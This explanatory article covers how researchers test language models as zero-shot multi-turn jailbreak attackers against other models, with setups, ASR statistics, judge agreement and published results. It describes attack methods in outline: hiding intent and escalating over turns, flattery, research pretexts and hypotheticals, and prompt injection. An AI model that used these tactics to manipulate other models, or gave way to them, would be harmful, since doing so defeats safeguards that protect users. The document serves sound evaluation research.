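# Zero-Shot Multi-Turn Jailbreaking by Language Models: What Tests of an Unaided Attacker Measure

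## How does a test of one language model jailbreaking another work?

In a zero-shot multi-turn jailbreaking test, one language model tries to persuade another to produce content that the second model's developers trained it to refuse. Researchers instruct the attacking model to pursue a harmful goal, then let the two models exchange messages up to a fixed limit. The attacking model sees no worked examples and has had no special training for the task, so any skill it shows comes from its ordinary training. Each success is a jailbreak, and researchers usually report the percentage of harmful goals that the attacking model achieved.

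### What the target has learned to refuse

A language model trained only on large amounts of text has not been taught to refuse requests, so developers train it further. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the model on people's ratings of its outputs. In adversarial training, they devise attacks and train the model to refuse them. Neither method guarantees that the model will refuse, and the report notes that attackers routinely find new attacks that work on new models. Companies therefore add other safeguards, such as classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A tester has to say whether the target is the model alone or the whole product, including these safeguards.

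Older refusal training taught models either to comply in full or to decline. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how brittle this can be in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI. They gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two wordings of a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics, both asking for the same information. The model answered the neutral wording in full and refused the one that sounded more sinister. Much of jailbreaking relies on this difference between how a request sounds and what it asks for.

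For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a training method it calls safe-completions. The reward for each reply is h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer can still get a substantial one. This slightly complicates testing, because a reply may now contain neither a refusal nor anything harmful, so a tester who only counts refusals will get the wrong number of failed attacks.

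### One run, step by step

An attacker model writes messages to a target model, the target replies, and a judge decides whether a reply counts as a jailbreak. The judge can be a person but is often another language model. Different judges' verdicts differ, sometimes by a lot.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, ran one such test with 70 harmful requests in seven areas, including cybercrime and weapons. In each run, the attacker received one of these requests as its goal in its system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation starts. The target's system prompt described it only as a helpful assistant. The conversation opened with a neutral greeting, which the target answered. The attacker read the answer, planned its approach in a scratchpad that the target could not see, and sent a message. It read each reply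 before writing its next message, and the exchange ran without human intervention for ten turns, each made up of one attacker message and the target's reply.

Three language models, two of which (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) were also targets, then scored the target's replies from 0 to 5. Only a 5, reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success. As a control, the team also put the 70 requests to the targets directly. Even DeepSeek-V3, the target that complied most often, gave top-scoring replies to only about 4% of them. Most of the successes in the main experiment therefore depended on the conversation with the attacker.

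The same loop fits in three lines. This is a simplified form of the notation that Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, use for a range of multi-turn attacks:

qₜ ~ A(x, Hₜ₋₁)

rₜ ~ M(qₜ, Hₜ₋₁)

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ plus the pair (qₜ, rₜ)

Here x is the harmful goal and t is the turn number, which runs from 1 to the limit T. On turn t, the attacker A writes the message qₜ and the target M gives the reply rₜ. The history Hₜ₋₁ contains every message and reply before turn t, and the third line adds the newest pair to it. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", since language models normally pick their words with some randomness and the same test can come out differently on a second run. Both models receive the history, but only the attacker receives x.

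The judge then takes the goal, together with either the latest reply or the whole history, and returns a score. *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), defines an attack as successful if the score reaches a set threshold τ on some turn within the limit. Whether the judge reads one reply or the whole history matters when the target has given the harmful content away in pieces that are not alarming on their own.

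In the fuller version from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker also receives a strategy and the judge's scores for earlier turns. The first line above removes both, leaving the attacker with only the goal and the conversation.

### The attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests tested for which the judge records a jailbreak. An attacker that gets one conversation for each of 50 requests and succeeds on 12 has an ASR of 24%.

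Fifty requests are a small sample of all the harmful things someone might ask for, so the 24% needs a margin. A common choice is the Wilson interval. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of requests and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

which for p = 0.24 and n = 50 comes to roughly 14% and 37%. That is wide. A second attacker with 18 successes on requests of the same kind would score 36%, with an interval from about 24% to 50%, and it would be rash to call it the better attacker on that evidence. With 120 successes on 500 requests the rate is still 24%, but the interval shrinks to between 20% and 28%.

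The interval accounts only for chance variation in which requests were sampled, and only if they are roughly a random sample from the population of interest. It cannot correct for a judge that errs in one direction. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between the ASR, which is an estimate, and the true rate it estimates. That true rate depends on which requests count, what counts as success and what the attacker was allowed to do. Two published ASRs can estimate different things, and if they do, collecting more data won't make them comparable.

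They also point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading. The rate is normally the fraction of *goals* that the attacker reached, however many attacks each one took, rather than the fraction of attacks that succeeded. If every attempt at a goal has an independent 5% chance of working, allowing ten attempts raises the chance of reaching the goal to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, without any improvement in the attacker.

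Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier benchmark and, without using an attacker model, sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with the randomness of its replies set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The benchmark's creators, also without an attacker model, had sent each request to the same model once and recorded a success rate of 31% using a different judge.

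### How a conversation differs from many tries

An attacker limited to ten messages can send them all in one conversation or send each in a new conversation. In a new conversation, the target model receives only that message, whereas in a continuing one it also receives everything said so far, including its own replies. The attacker can use this history by setting up an innocent context in early turns and introducing the harmful purpose late or in parts, so that no single message contains the whole request.

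Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2024) compared the options in *Exploring Straightforward Conversational Red-Teaming*. They used 100 harmful questions, allowed at most five attempts or five turns, and used the same model as attacker and target. A judge scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average of each question's highest score.

| What the target receives | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral |
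|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question, asked once | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.21 |
| The question, then a fixed complaint about each answer | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| Up to five fresh attempts; only the attacker remembers | 1.60 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 2.54 |
| One conversation that does not open with the question | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.59 | 2.64 |

Mere persistence, in the second row, achieved little. An attacker model helped much more. But the conversation beat the fresh attempts on only two of the four models, and for Mixtral the margin was slight, so "multi-turn" is not simply another word for "stronger". (These are average harm scores on old models, and most of them are low.)

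Other evidence is more favourable to multi-turn attacks. In experiments reported in *SoK*, Li and colleagues varied how an attack organised its purpose across the turns and, separately, how much text and how many queries it used. The organisation seemed to matter more than matched increases in length or queries. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, also reports higher success for conversations than for single prompts with the same harmful intents. However, a separate system wrote the single prompts, so the comparison changes both the writer and the format.

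### What "zero-shot" means, and where these tests came from

In machine learning, a "shot" is a worked example. A model performs a task zero-shot when it gets an instruction and no examples, and few-shot when the prompt includes some. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on the task. A model working zero-shot may well have seen discussions of jailbreaking in its training text. Chouldechova and colleagues use "one-shot" differently, for an ASR based on a single reply per request.

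Automated red-teaming, in which software attacks a model to find its faults, used these distinctions early. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which one model wrote questions for a chatbot and a classifier flagged offensive replies. The zero-shot attacker, working from a one-line prompt, produced half a million questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. A version trained by reinforcement learning got above 40%, but it mostly repeated one successful line of questioning, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot was also an easier target than a current model because it relied on a written prompt to keep it polite, while later models have refusal training.

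*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the next well-known step, PAIR, in which an attacker model proposes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a judge's score, and uses them to revise the prompt within the same run. The attacker has a continuing conversation, but the target receives each new prompt with no history, so PAIR makes repeated single-turn attempts in the sense used here. It is also not zero-shot, because the attacker's instructions include examples.

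Later studies tested full conversations. Kour and colleagues used ordinary models as attackers, and Hagendorff and colleagues then used reasoning models. Perez and colleagues had already run dialogues of up to eight turns in 2022 and found that offensive replies became more common as the dialogues went on. Specialised training has also returned. In 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model that it trained as an attacker and keeps apart from its products. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material such as a web page or an email that another model will read. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them.

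### One experiment, two measurements

The same conversations can help assess both how able the attackers are and how robust the targets are. Hagendorff and colleagues paired four attackers with nine targets. Grouped by attacker, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 90% of the 70 requests for DeepSeek-R1 to about 13% for Qwen3 235B. Grouped by target, it ranged from 90% for DeepSeek-V3 to about 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. An ASR of 90% reported without its grouping could therefore describe either an attacker or a target.

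Developers mostly publish the second sort of test, which uses attacks to evaluate their own model. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the model's behaviour on single-turn and multi-turn harmful requests separately. The model did somewhat worse than recent Claude models on single-turn requests and about as well as its predecessor on multi-turn ones. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes automated attackers that the company used against its own model. The kind of zero-shot multi-turn jailbreaking test discussed here instead scores the attacker, using the target models to measure its ability.

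Rating a target and rating an attacker call for different designs. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. It rated each target by the highest attack success rate (ASR) that any attacker achieved against it, on the grounds that one strong attacker is enough to breach a system. It rated each attacker by its average result across all targets. The paper also argues that developers should measure a model's ability to attack before release, separately from its ability to defend.

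A tester measuring a target's robustness has good reason to equip the attacker as well as possible, with proven strategies, feedback and many tries, because real adversaries may have all of these. But if the aim is to measure what the attacker can do by itself, each of these additions makes the score partly reflect someone else's skill.

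## When is an attacker model unaided?

An unaided attacker model must work zero-shot and get no auxiliary information, meaning nothing beyond the goal and the conversation. The second condition is needed because a zero-shot attacker, which has no worked examples or special training, can still be given advice on how to jailbreak.

Kour and colleagues call their attackers zero-shot, which fits the usual definition because the instructions contain no examples. But the instructions do include three general approaches, and the attackers mostly stuck to them. Hagendorff and colleagues gave their attackers more help, with a system prompt that included persuasive strategies, guidance on attacking over several turns and advice on handling refusals. They present this setup as minimal, and it is minimal relative to attack systems built from several cooperating models, but the attackers are still not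 unaided. They also report that an attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak did not appear able to succeed.

Conversely, an attacker can be given no instructions on how to proceed and still not be zero-shot. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker for multi-turn jailbreaking without using any existing strategies or outside data. It was not zero-shot because it had practised the task.

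### Eight kinds of help

An attacker model always needs some instructions, so a tester must distinguish stating the task from helping with it. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) makes this distinction for tests of AI agents. It counts a required output format or an assigned role as part of the task. Demonstrations, planning routines and rules for retrying belong to the scaffold, the prompts and software that testers build around a model. In a jailbreaking test, the task consists of the harmful goal, the instruction to pursue it in conversation, and the rules of the test, and anything else counts as help.

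A tester can give the attacker a list of named strategies or assign one per conversation. Either way, the attacker doesn't have to come up with its own approach. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) assigned one strategy per conversation, sometimes using strategies from experienced human red-teamers and sometimes telling the attacker to pick its own. An unaided attacker may still follow a strategy, as long as it came up with the strategy itself.

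Worked examples show the attacker what a finished attack looks like, including its wording and pace. They overlap with strategies because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a method can convey its strategy through a few examples.

A plan template sets the order of the conversation, such as what to discuss first and when to approach the real goal. It is more specific than a strategy because it also covers timing. Some of the methods that Zhang and colleagues analyse go further and write the whole sequence of messages before the conversation starts.

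Judge scores give the attacker information about its progress that it would otherwise have to infer from the target's replies. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), a heavily equipped attack system, the judge rates every reply 0, 1 or 2 and adds a short reason. Attackers may not be good at assessing their own progress. When Kritz and colleagues had the attacker evaluate its own success in preliminary runs, it reported too many successes, so they brought in a separate judge.

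A judge can also help an attacker without giving it a score. In one variant from Kour and colleagues, the attacker wrote five candidate messages on each turn, the target answered all five, and the conversation continued from the answer the judge rated most harmful. The attacker's prompt contained no feedback, so reading it alone would not reveal the judge's help.

Memory of failed attempts gives the attacker information about what this target refuses. Kritz and colleagues kept each failed conversation in the attacker's context, along with the judge's verdict and the attacker's own reflections, and cleared this record when they moved to a new strategy. *ATTCK-R* also saves tactics that worked on one goal so that the attacker can reuse them on later goals. Later results therefore depend partly on earlier ones, but the usual confidence interval for an attack success rate (ASR) treats the goals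 as independent.

Facts about the target include its system prompt, the filters around it and any reasoning it displays before answering. Zhang and colleagues give the attacker no access to the target's system prompt, safety classifiers or internal workings, and let it read only the replies. A tester can easily leak visible reasoning by accident. If the target's output includes its reasoning and the tester's software passes on the whole output, the attacker can read why its last message failed.

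Search and code tools let the attacker find out and do more. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists external tools among the ordinary ways to improve a trained model's performance. In a jailbreaking test, a search engine would make the ban on strategies largely ineffective, since the attacker could look up published ones.

The prompt doesn't show whether a model was trained as an attacker. *Jailbreak-Zero*, by Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, describes a method with a zero-shot mode and a mode that fine-tunes the attacker to exploit one target's weaknesses. This fine-tuning also stores information about the target in the attacker's weights.

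### The budget is separate

A tester could give an unaided attacker five turns or five thousand. More turns and restarts give it more chances but no information about how to attack, so any description of a test should list the attack budget separately. Zhang and colleagues count four quantities: turns, retries, queries to the target and the number of strategies sampled.

The number of turns alone can mislead, because attacks with the same number of turns can send the target different numbers of queries. In the notation of Li and colleagues, an attack may run Kₜ parallel conversations on turn t, so over N turns it sends at most K₁ + K₂ + … + K_N queries. The plain conversation that Kour and colleagues tested has five turns and Kₜ = 1, so it makes five queries. Their variant with five candidates per turn makes 25 queries over the same five turns.

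Restarts can increase the attacker's budget, the help it receives, or both. An attacker that starts ten conversations with no memory of the others gets ten attempts. If it retains memory of earlier conversations, it also has auxiliary information.

### Five published setups

The table classifies five setups by what the attacker received. A judge also scored the results in all five, but the third column covers only what the judge contributed during the attack.

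| Setup | Strategies and planning | Judge's role during the attack | Memory of earlier attempts | Budget per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kour and colleagues, single conversation | Three suggested approaches | None | None | 5 turns, 5 target queries |
| Kour and colleagues, five candidates per turn | The same three approaches | Selects the message to keep on each turn | None | 5 turns, 25 target queries |
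| Hagendorff and colleagues | Suggested strategies, advice on refusals and on multi-turn attacks; private scratchpad | None | None | 10 turns |
| Kritz and colleagues | General guidance, plus an assigned or self-chosen strategy; planning stage before each conversation | Verdict and reason after each conversation | Failed conversations under the same strategy | Repeated conversations for each strategy, with a fixed number of turns |
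| *ATTCK-R* | Stored tactics from earlier successes | Score and reason on every turn | Running record of refusals, progress and tactics used; plan for each restart | A turn limit, plus restarts |

None of these attackers is unaided. The attacker in the single conversation from Kour and colleagues comes closest, and deleting a few lines from its instructions would probably make it unaided. Kritz and colleagues sometimes let the attacker choose its own strategy, but it still had the help of the general guidance, the verdicts and the memory.

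### Borderline cases

Kritz and colleagues told the attacker how many turns each conversation would last. This helps the attacker, which has to move faster with three turns than with ten. But the limit is a rule of the test and contains nothing about jailbreaking or the target, so it seems fair to count it as part of the task. METR (2024), which evaluates what AI models can do, takes a similar view in its guidelines for capability tests. It treats an agent's failure to use its remaining budget as an easily fixed fault, and suggests telling the agent how much is left as one fix. The tester should still report whether the attacker knew the limit, and should tell every attacker or none.

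An attacker can reason privately in a blank scratchpad before each message and still count as unaided. The scratchpad provides more computation and a place to plan out of the target's sight, but no new information, since everything in it comes from the attacker. (Kritz and colleagues, whose attackers planned before the conversation, had to warn them not to think aloud during it because the target would read that too.) If the tester adds headings for what to consider at each stage, the scratchpad becomes a plan template.

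Researchers should report whether the attacker reasoned at all, but they often don't. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic evaluations of language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

An attacker model can get help from a prompt that was tuned by trial and error. Hagendorff and colleagues optimised their system prompt through "extensive pretesting". Kritz and colleagues first had a person guide the attacker, then built the prompts that had worked best into an automatic procedure. Even a one-sentence prompt with no strategy in it can provide this help if the tester kept it because attackers succeeded with it.

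Tuning can also inflate the score by luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 wordings, each on 50 fresh requests, and every wording has a true success rate of 24%. The best of the 20 will still score about 35% on average. METR's guidelines address this by using separate tasks for development and the final test. This removes the inflation due to luck, but the chosen wording still reflects what the tester learned about successful attacks, and it may suit the model used for tuning better than it suits other models.

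A sensible rule would let researchers revise the attacker's instructions only until the model attempts the right task. In the experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues, Qwen3 235B sometimes took the wrong role and tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. Researchers could reword the instructions to fix that under this rule, but they would be helping the attacker if they reworded them to get more jailbreaks or kept whichever draft happened to produce the most.

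Many models refuse to act as attackers. Kritz and colleagues first got the model to cooperate in a preliminary conversation, then gave it general guidance on techniques in a separate step. The separation is useful because a plain statement that the test is authorised might change a model's willingness to attack without changing its knowledge of how to do so. Some models will accept such a statement more readily than others, so the tester should report its wording.

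The unaided condition limits what is in the attacker's context during the test, but not what the model learned about jailbreaking in training. METR advises developers to keep solutions to test tasks out of the training data, but jailbreaking methods are spread across a large and growing literature, not contained in a short set of solutions that developers could remove. A newer attacker may therefore know more published methods than an older one, and both still count as unaided. Whether a given success came from recall or fresh reasoning is a separate question about the score.

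### The case for withholding help

The best reason to withhold help is to make scores comparable. If two teams test different models with different scaffolds, the difference in scores partly reflects the teams' scaffolds. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds each on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder questions, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. The simplest scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools, so the structure of the scaffolds may not account for the whole difference.

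A tester could instead give every attacker the same help, as Kritz and colleagues did with their fixed procedure. This is a fairer comparison than letting each team choose, but someone still has to decide which help to standardise, and the choice may favour some models. There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that some way of improving a model's performance will always remain, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate. Giving no help at least sets an amount that two teams can agree on.

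Unaided tests also take little work to set up, which is partly why Kour and colleagues chose short zero-shot instructions. Good elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance, takes skilled labour. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in one study, and did less for the rest. A test that needs no such work depends less on the tester's skill, and other people can repeat it when a new model comes out.

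### The case against

A model that fails at a task unaided may succeed with a little help. METR gives several reasons to test models with enhancements. Users of a widely available model will try many approaches, and someone who steals a model can fine-tune it. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to pass a safety test by adjusting a model to fail the specific tasks in it. The Google DeepMind paper adds that a technique discovered later could reveal that a model was released without sufficient safeguards. It recommends that testers put in as much effort as a motivated bad actor would.

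METR's guidelines conflict directly with the unaided condition. They distinguish "spurious" failures, which testers should fix, from real limits on ability. A failure is spurious if the model lacks a few facts or pieces of advice that would help on every task and that one passage added to every prompt would supply. A short list of general jailbreaking strategies arguably fits that description. On this view, a tester who withholds the list records a fault in the test as a weakness in the model. However, METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

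The disagreement is mostly about what the score is for. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what a skilled user could do with it, but an unaided test measures only what the model does without help. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) suggests treating capability results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin above them. This works reasonably well for a single model. If the judge is right, an attacker that reaches 30% of its goals without help can reach at least about 30% with a user's help.

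Lower bounds are less useful for ranking attackers. Suppose attacker A scores 30% unaided and attacker B scores 20%. With good strategies and feedback, A might rise to 40% and B to 70%, which would reverse their order even though both lower bounds were correct. Starace's results make this a concern because some models gained far more from scaffolding than others, and his prediction that the more capable ones would gain less was wrong. But he also cites an evaluation of 33 scaffolds by Ndzomga (2026) in which scores shifted while the order of the models stayed stable. Unaided rankings may therefore change less with help than unaided scores do, but testers would have to check this for jailbreaking by running the same attackers with and without help.

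## How well do models attack with a single instruction?

In 2024, ordinary chat models could already act as attackers with one short instruction, though they had little success against better-defended targets. A year later, reasoning models were given a longer instruction and tested on 70 harmful requests. For most of these requests, at least one of nine targets gave a fully harmful reply. Both instructions included some advice on how to attack, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would have done unaided.

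### Chat models in 2024

Kour and colleagues at IBM used four models as both attackers and targets. In three of the six tactics they compared, an attacker model held a five-turn conversation with a copy of itself. The table shows the results for these three tactics. As before, each figure is the highest harm score for each question, from 1 to 5, averaged over 100 questions.

| How the attacker ran the conversation | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral |
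|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened with the harmful question | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 2.23 |
| Chose its own opening | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.59 | 2.64 |
| Chose its own opening and wrote five candidate messages per turn | 1.46 | 1.54 | 2.17 | 3.12 |

On three of the four models, attackers did better when they could hide their purpose at the start. Trying five candidates per turn raised the scores further on all four. But the same judge picked the most harmful of the five replies and produced the final scores, so this attacker had five chances per turn to get a high score from it. The five-candidate attacker's lead over the plain conversation was statistically significant for GPT-3.5 Turbo but not for Llama 2 70B or Mixtral.

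It is hard to tell from these averages how many attacks succeeded. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was supposed to give a 1 for a refusal or a safe redirection and a 5 for full compliance. Mixtral's average of 2.64 could mean that 41% of the questions scored 5 and the rest scored 1, or that every question scored 2 or 3. A tester who counts only fives would record an attack success rate (ASR) of 41% in the first case and zero in the second.

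Kour and colleagues also paired every attacker with every target. Here the attacker chose its own opening and sent one message per turn.

| Attacker | Against Llama 2 13B | Against Llama 2 70B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo | Against Mixtral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.64 | 1.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.89 | 1.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.92 | 1.49 |
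| Mixtral | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Average | 1.26 | 1.39 | 1.54 | 2.02 | |

Mixtral was the best attacker against every target, but the choice of target mattered more than the choice of attacker. The targets' averages range from 1.26 to 2.02, while the attackers' range from 1.39 to 1.84. The other attackers' averages differ by at most 0.12, which is little basis for ranking them.

The paper reports a strong correlation between how well a model attacks and how easily other models can attack it, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, and the rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Two random rankings of four models would agree at least this well one time in six. Each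 model's score against itself also counts towards both its average as an attacker and its average as a target, which makes the two rankings more similar.

Kour and colleagues attribute Mixtral's success to its lack of extensive safety training, which would make it more willing both to answer harmful questions and to follow an instruction to attack. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, the other models' low attack scores may partly reflect reluctance rather than a lack of skill.

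### Reasoning models in 2025

Hagendorff and colleagues used four reasoning models as attackers in the ten-turn setup described earlier. The detailed figures below come from their 2025 preprint. The version published in *Nature Communications* in 2026 has the same attackers and overall success rate.

| Attacker | Requests with a top score from at least one target | ASR | Average harm score over all turns (0 to 5) | Refusals it drew from targets |
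|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 | 90% | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 | 87.14% | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 | 71.43% | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 | 12.86% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

Each attacker held 630 conversations, one for each of 70 requests with each of nine targets. The ASR is the percentage of requests, not conversations, for which the attacker got a top-scoring reply from at least one target, and DeepSeek-R1's was 90%. The paper's 95% interval for that figure, 81% to 95%, matches the Wilson interval for 70 requests.

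DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini differ by only two requests, and their order reverses on the average harm score. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail after it had succeeded, while DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped. Which is the better attacker depends on whether one success is enough.

The targets differed even more. With all four attackers combined, Claude 4 Sonnet gave top-scoring replies on 2.86% of the requests (two of the 70). The rate was 32.86% for Llama 3.1 70B, 34.29% for o4-mini, 61.43% for GPT-4o, 71.43% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, and 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

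Counting refusals would have shown these differences less clearly. Claude 4 Sonnet refused in only about half of its replies, although it almost never fully met an attacker's goal. Many messages in a gradual attack are harmless, and a target can safely answer them. Grok 3 added disclaimers to about 60% of its replies, such as saying the content was fictional or educational, but the authors describe it as relatively easy to jailbreak.

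Testing in conversation can show differences between targets that direct requests miss. When the team put the 70 requests to the targets directly, as a control, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 had similar average harm scores, 0.46 and 0.52 out of 5. When attacked in conversation, Claude 4 Sonnet gave way on two requests and DeepSeek-V3 on 63.

However, the control gave each target one chance to reply to each request, while the main experiment gave it up to 40 (ten turns with each of four attackers). The extra chances may explain some of the gap. Persistence alone probably explains little of it, since repeating a fixed complaint for five turns in the IBM experiment raised harm scores only slightly, but that experiment used older models. A control that repeated each request for ten turns without an attacker model would show how much repetition contributes.

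### How far the three judges agreed

Hagendorff and colleagues measured agreement among their three judge models in two ways. The intraclass correlation, which is high when judges' numerical scores rise and fall together, averaged 0.88. Cohen's kappa, which measures how often judges choose exactly the same category, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

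The lower figure is the more relevant one for the ASR. Two judges who give a reply a 4 and a 5 agree closely about how harmful it is, but only one of them has recorded a jailbreak. (Neither statistic looks at the line between 4 and 5 in particular, so agreement there could be better or worse than 0.52 suggests.)

The wording of the scale also affects the scores. When the team rescored the outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash with a more lenient scale from another study, the share with the top score rose from 3.1% to 5.7%. A top score also does not guarantee that the instructions would work. The researchers checked some of the harmful replies for accuracy but could not check them all.

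### What the 97% figure counts

The abstract gives an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests drew a top-scoring reply in at least one combination of attacker and target. With four attackers and nine targets, each request had 36 conversations in which to succeed, so the rate is not the chance that a single attack works.

The share of individual conversations that succeeded must have been much lower, and the paper's other figures give rough limits. The experiment comprised 4 × 9 × 70 = 2,520 conversations. The seven targets listed above gave way on a total of 255 requests, counting each target separately, so at least 255 conversations, or 10%, produced a top score.

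Only the rescoring exercise with Gemini 2.5 Flash gives an upper limit. If 3.1% of replies got the top score and each conversation had ten replies, at most 31% of those conversations succeeded, and that would require every top score to fall in a different conversation. The ASR for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 71.43%, both as an attacker and as a target.

Many of the unsuccessful conversations nearly succeeded, though. Against permissive targets such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the three stronger attackers' highest scores for each request often averaged above 4.5. Qwen3 235B rarely averaged above 2 against any target. So the 97.14% figure greatly overstates how often a single attack met the strict standard, but a strong attacker usually got seriously harmful material from a permissive target.

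### How much the instruction supplied

The attackers' detailed instruction listed eight persuasion techniques and told each attacker to start with harmless requests and escalate, keep its strategy hidden, and keep asking for detail once the target complied. The researchers thought that tuning the instruction further than they had in pretesting would probably make it more effective.

The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the attackers' messages with ten categories of persuasion, most of which research assistants had identified by reading sample conversations. Flattery or rapport-building appeared in about 85% of cases, an educational or research pretext in 69% and a hypothetical setting in 66%. The attackers' instruction listed all three of these techniques, but not dense technical language, which appeared in 44%. The team concluded that the attackers showed "little additional creativity". In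 the one conversation printed in the paper, Grok 3 Mini starts its private planning by going through the instruction's list almost item by item.

That conclusion needs some care because the categories are too broad to show invention within them. An ingenious pretext and a lazy one get the same label. The labelling model also labelled each message separately, so it could not recognise a strategy that unfolded over several turns, where a planning attacker would have the most room to be original.

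We also can't tell from the labels what the attackers would have done without the list. Flattery and false pretexts are well known, so a model could have learned about them in training. The best evidence is the researchers' remark, mentioned earlier, that an attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak did not appear able to succeed. This suggests that the advice mattered a good deal, but not which part of it helped. A test that removed only the list of techniques from the instruction would be more informative.

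### Tests from 2026

Most published work on attacker models in 2026 trains them and tests untrained models only for comparison. For example, in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested small models at Microsoft before and after training. The untrained attacker received a goal and a prompt describing an attack strategy, but no worked examples. It had up to five turns against GPT-4.1 and could read the target's replies.

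The paper reports each trained attacker's attack success rate (ASR) and its gain over the untrained model. Subtracting the gain from the ASR gives the untrained model's rate. All the rates are for HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and were scored by a classifier.

| Untrained attacker | One message | Up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 33% | 60% |
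| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 0.5% | Not tested |

Each rate is for one attacker against one target, so the 60% is much closer than the 97.14% to the success rate of a typical attack. The 60% is also high for a small model with one strategy prompt. The larger Qwen2.5 model gained far more from the extra turns than the smaller one did, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

An attacker's measured success can depend greatly on its strategy, even when it gets only one. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried attacking with a version of GPT-4o that had lost its refusal training. It achieved 11.5% of the HarmBench goals in the multi-turn setup above and 35.5% with a published method of gradual escalation.

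*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports lower success rates for a zero-shot attacker, Qwen3 8B, which averaged 33.89% on the kinds of goal used to train other attackers and 20.87% on unfamiliar kinds. Training raised these rates to 85% and 29.35%. Every attacker failed on some of the unfamiliar goals because an earlier step in the testers' software had wrongly changed their meaning, so those zeros don't measure the attackers' ability.

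The closest evidence for frontier models comes from prompt injection. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5.5 to write a single attack for each of a set of scenarios from a 2025 competition, without first trying anything on the target, GPT-5.1. On average, it succeeded about as often as the competition's human red-teamers. In a separate exercise that allowed repeated attempts, GPT-5.5 kept pace with the specially trained GPT-Red on easy tasks but stalled on harder ones.

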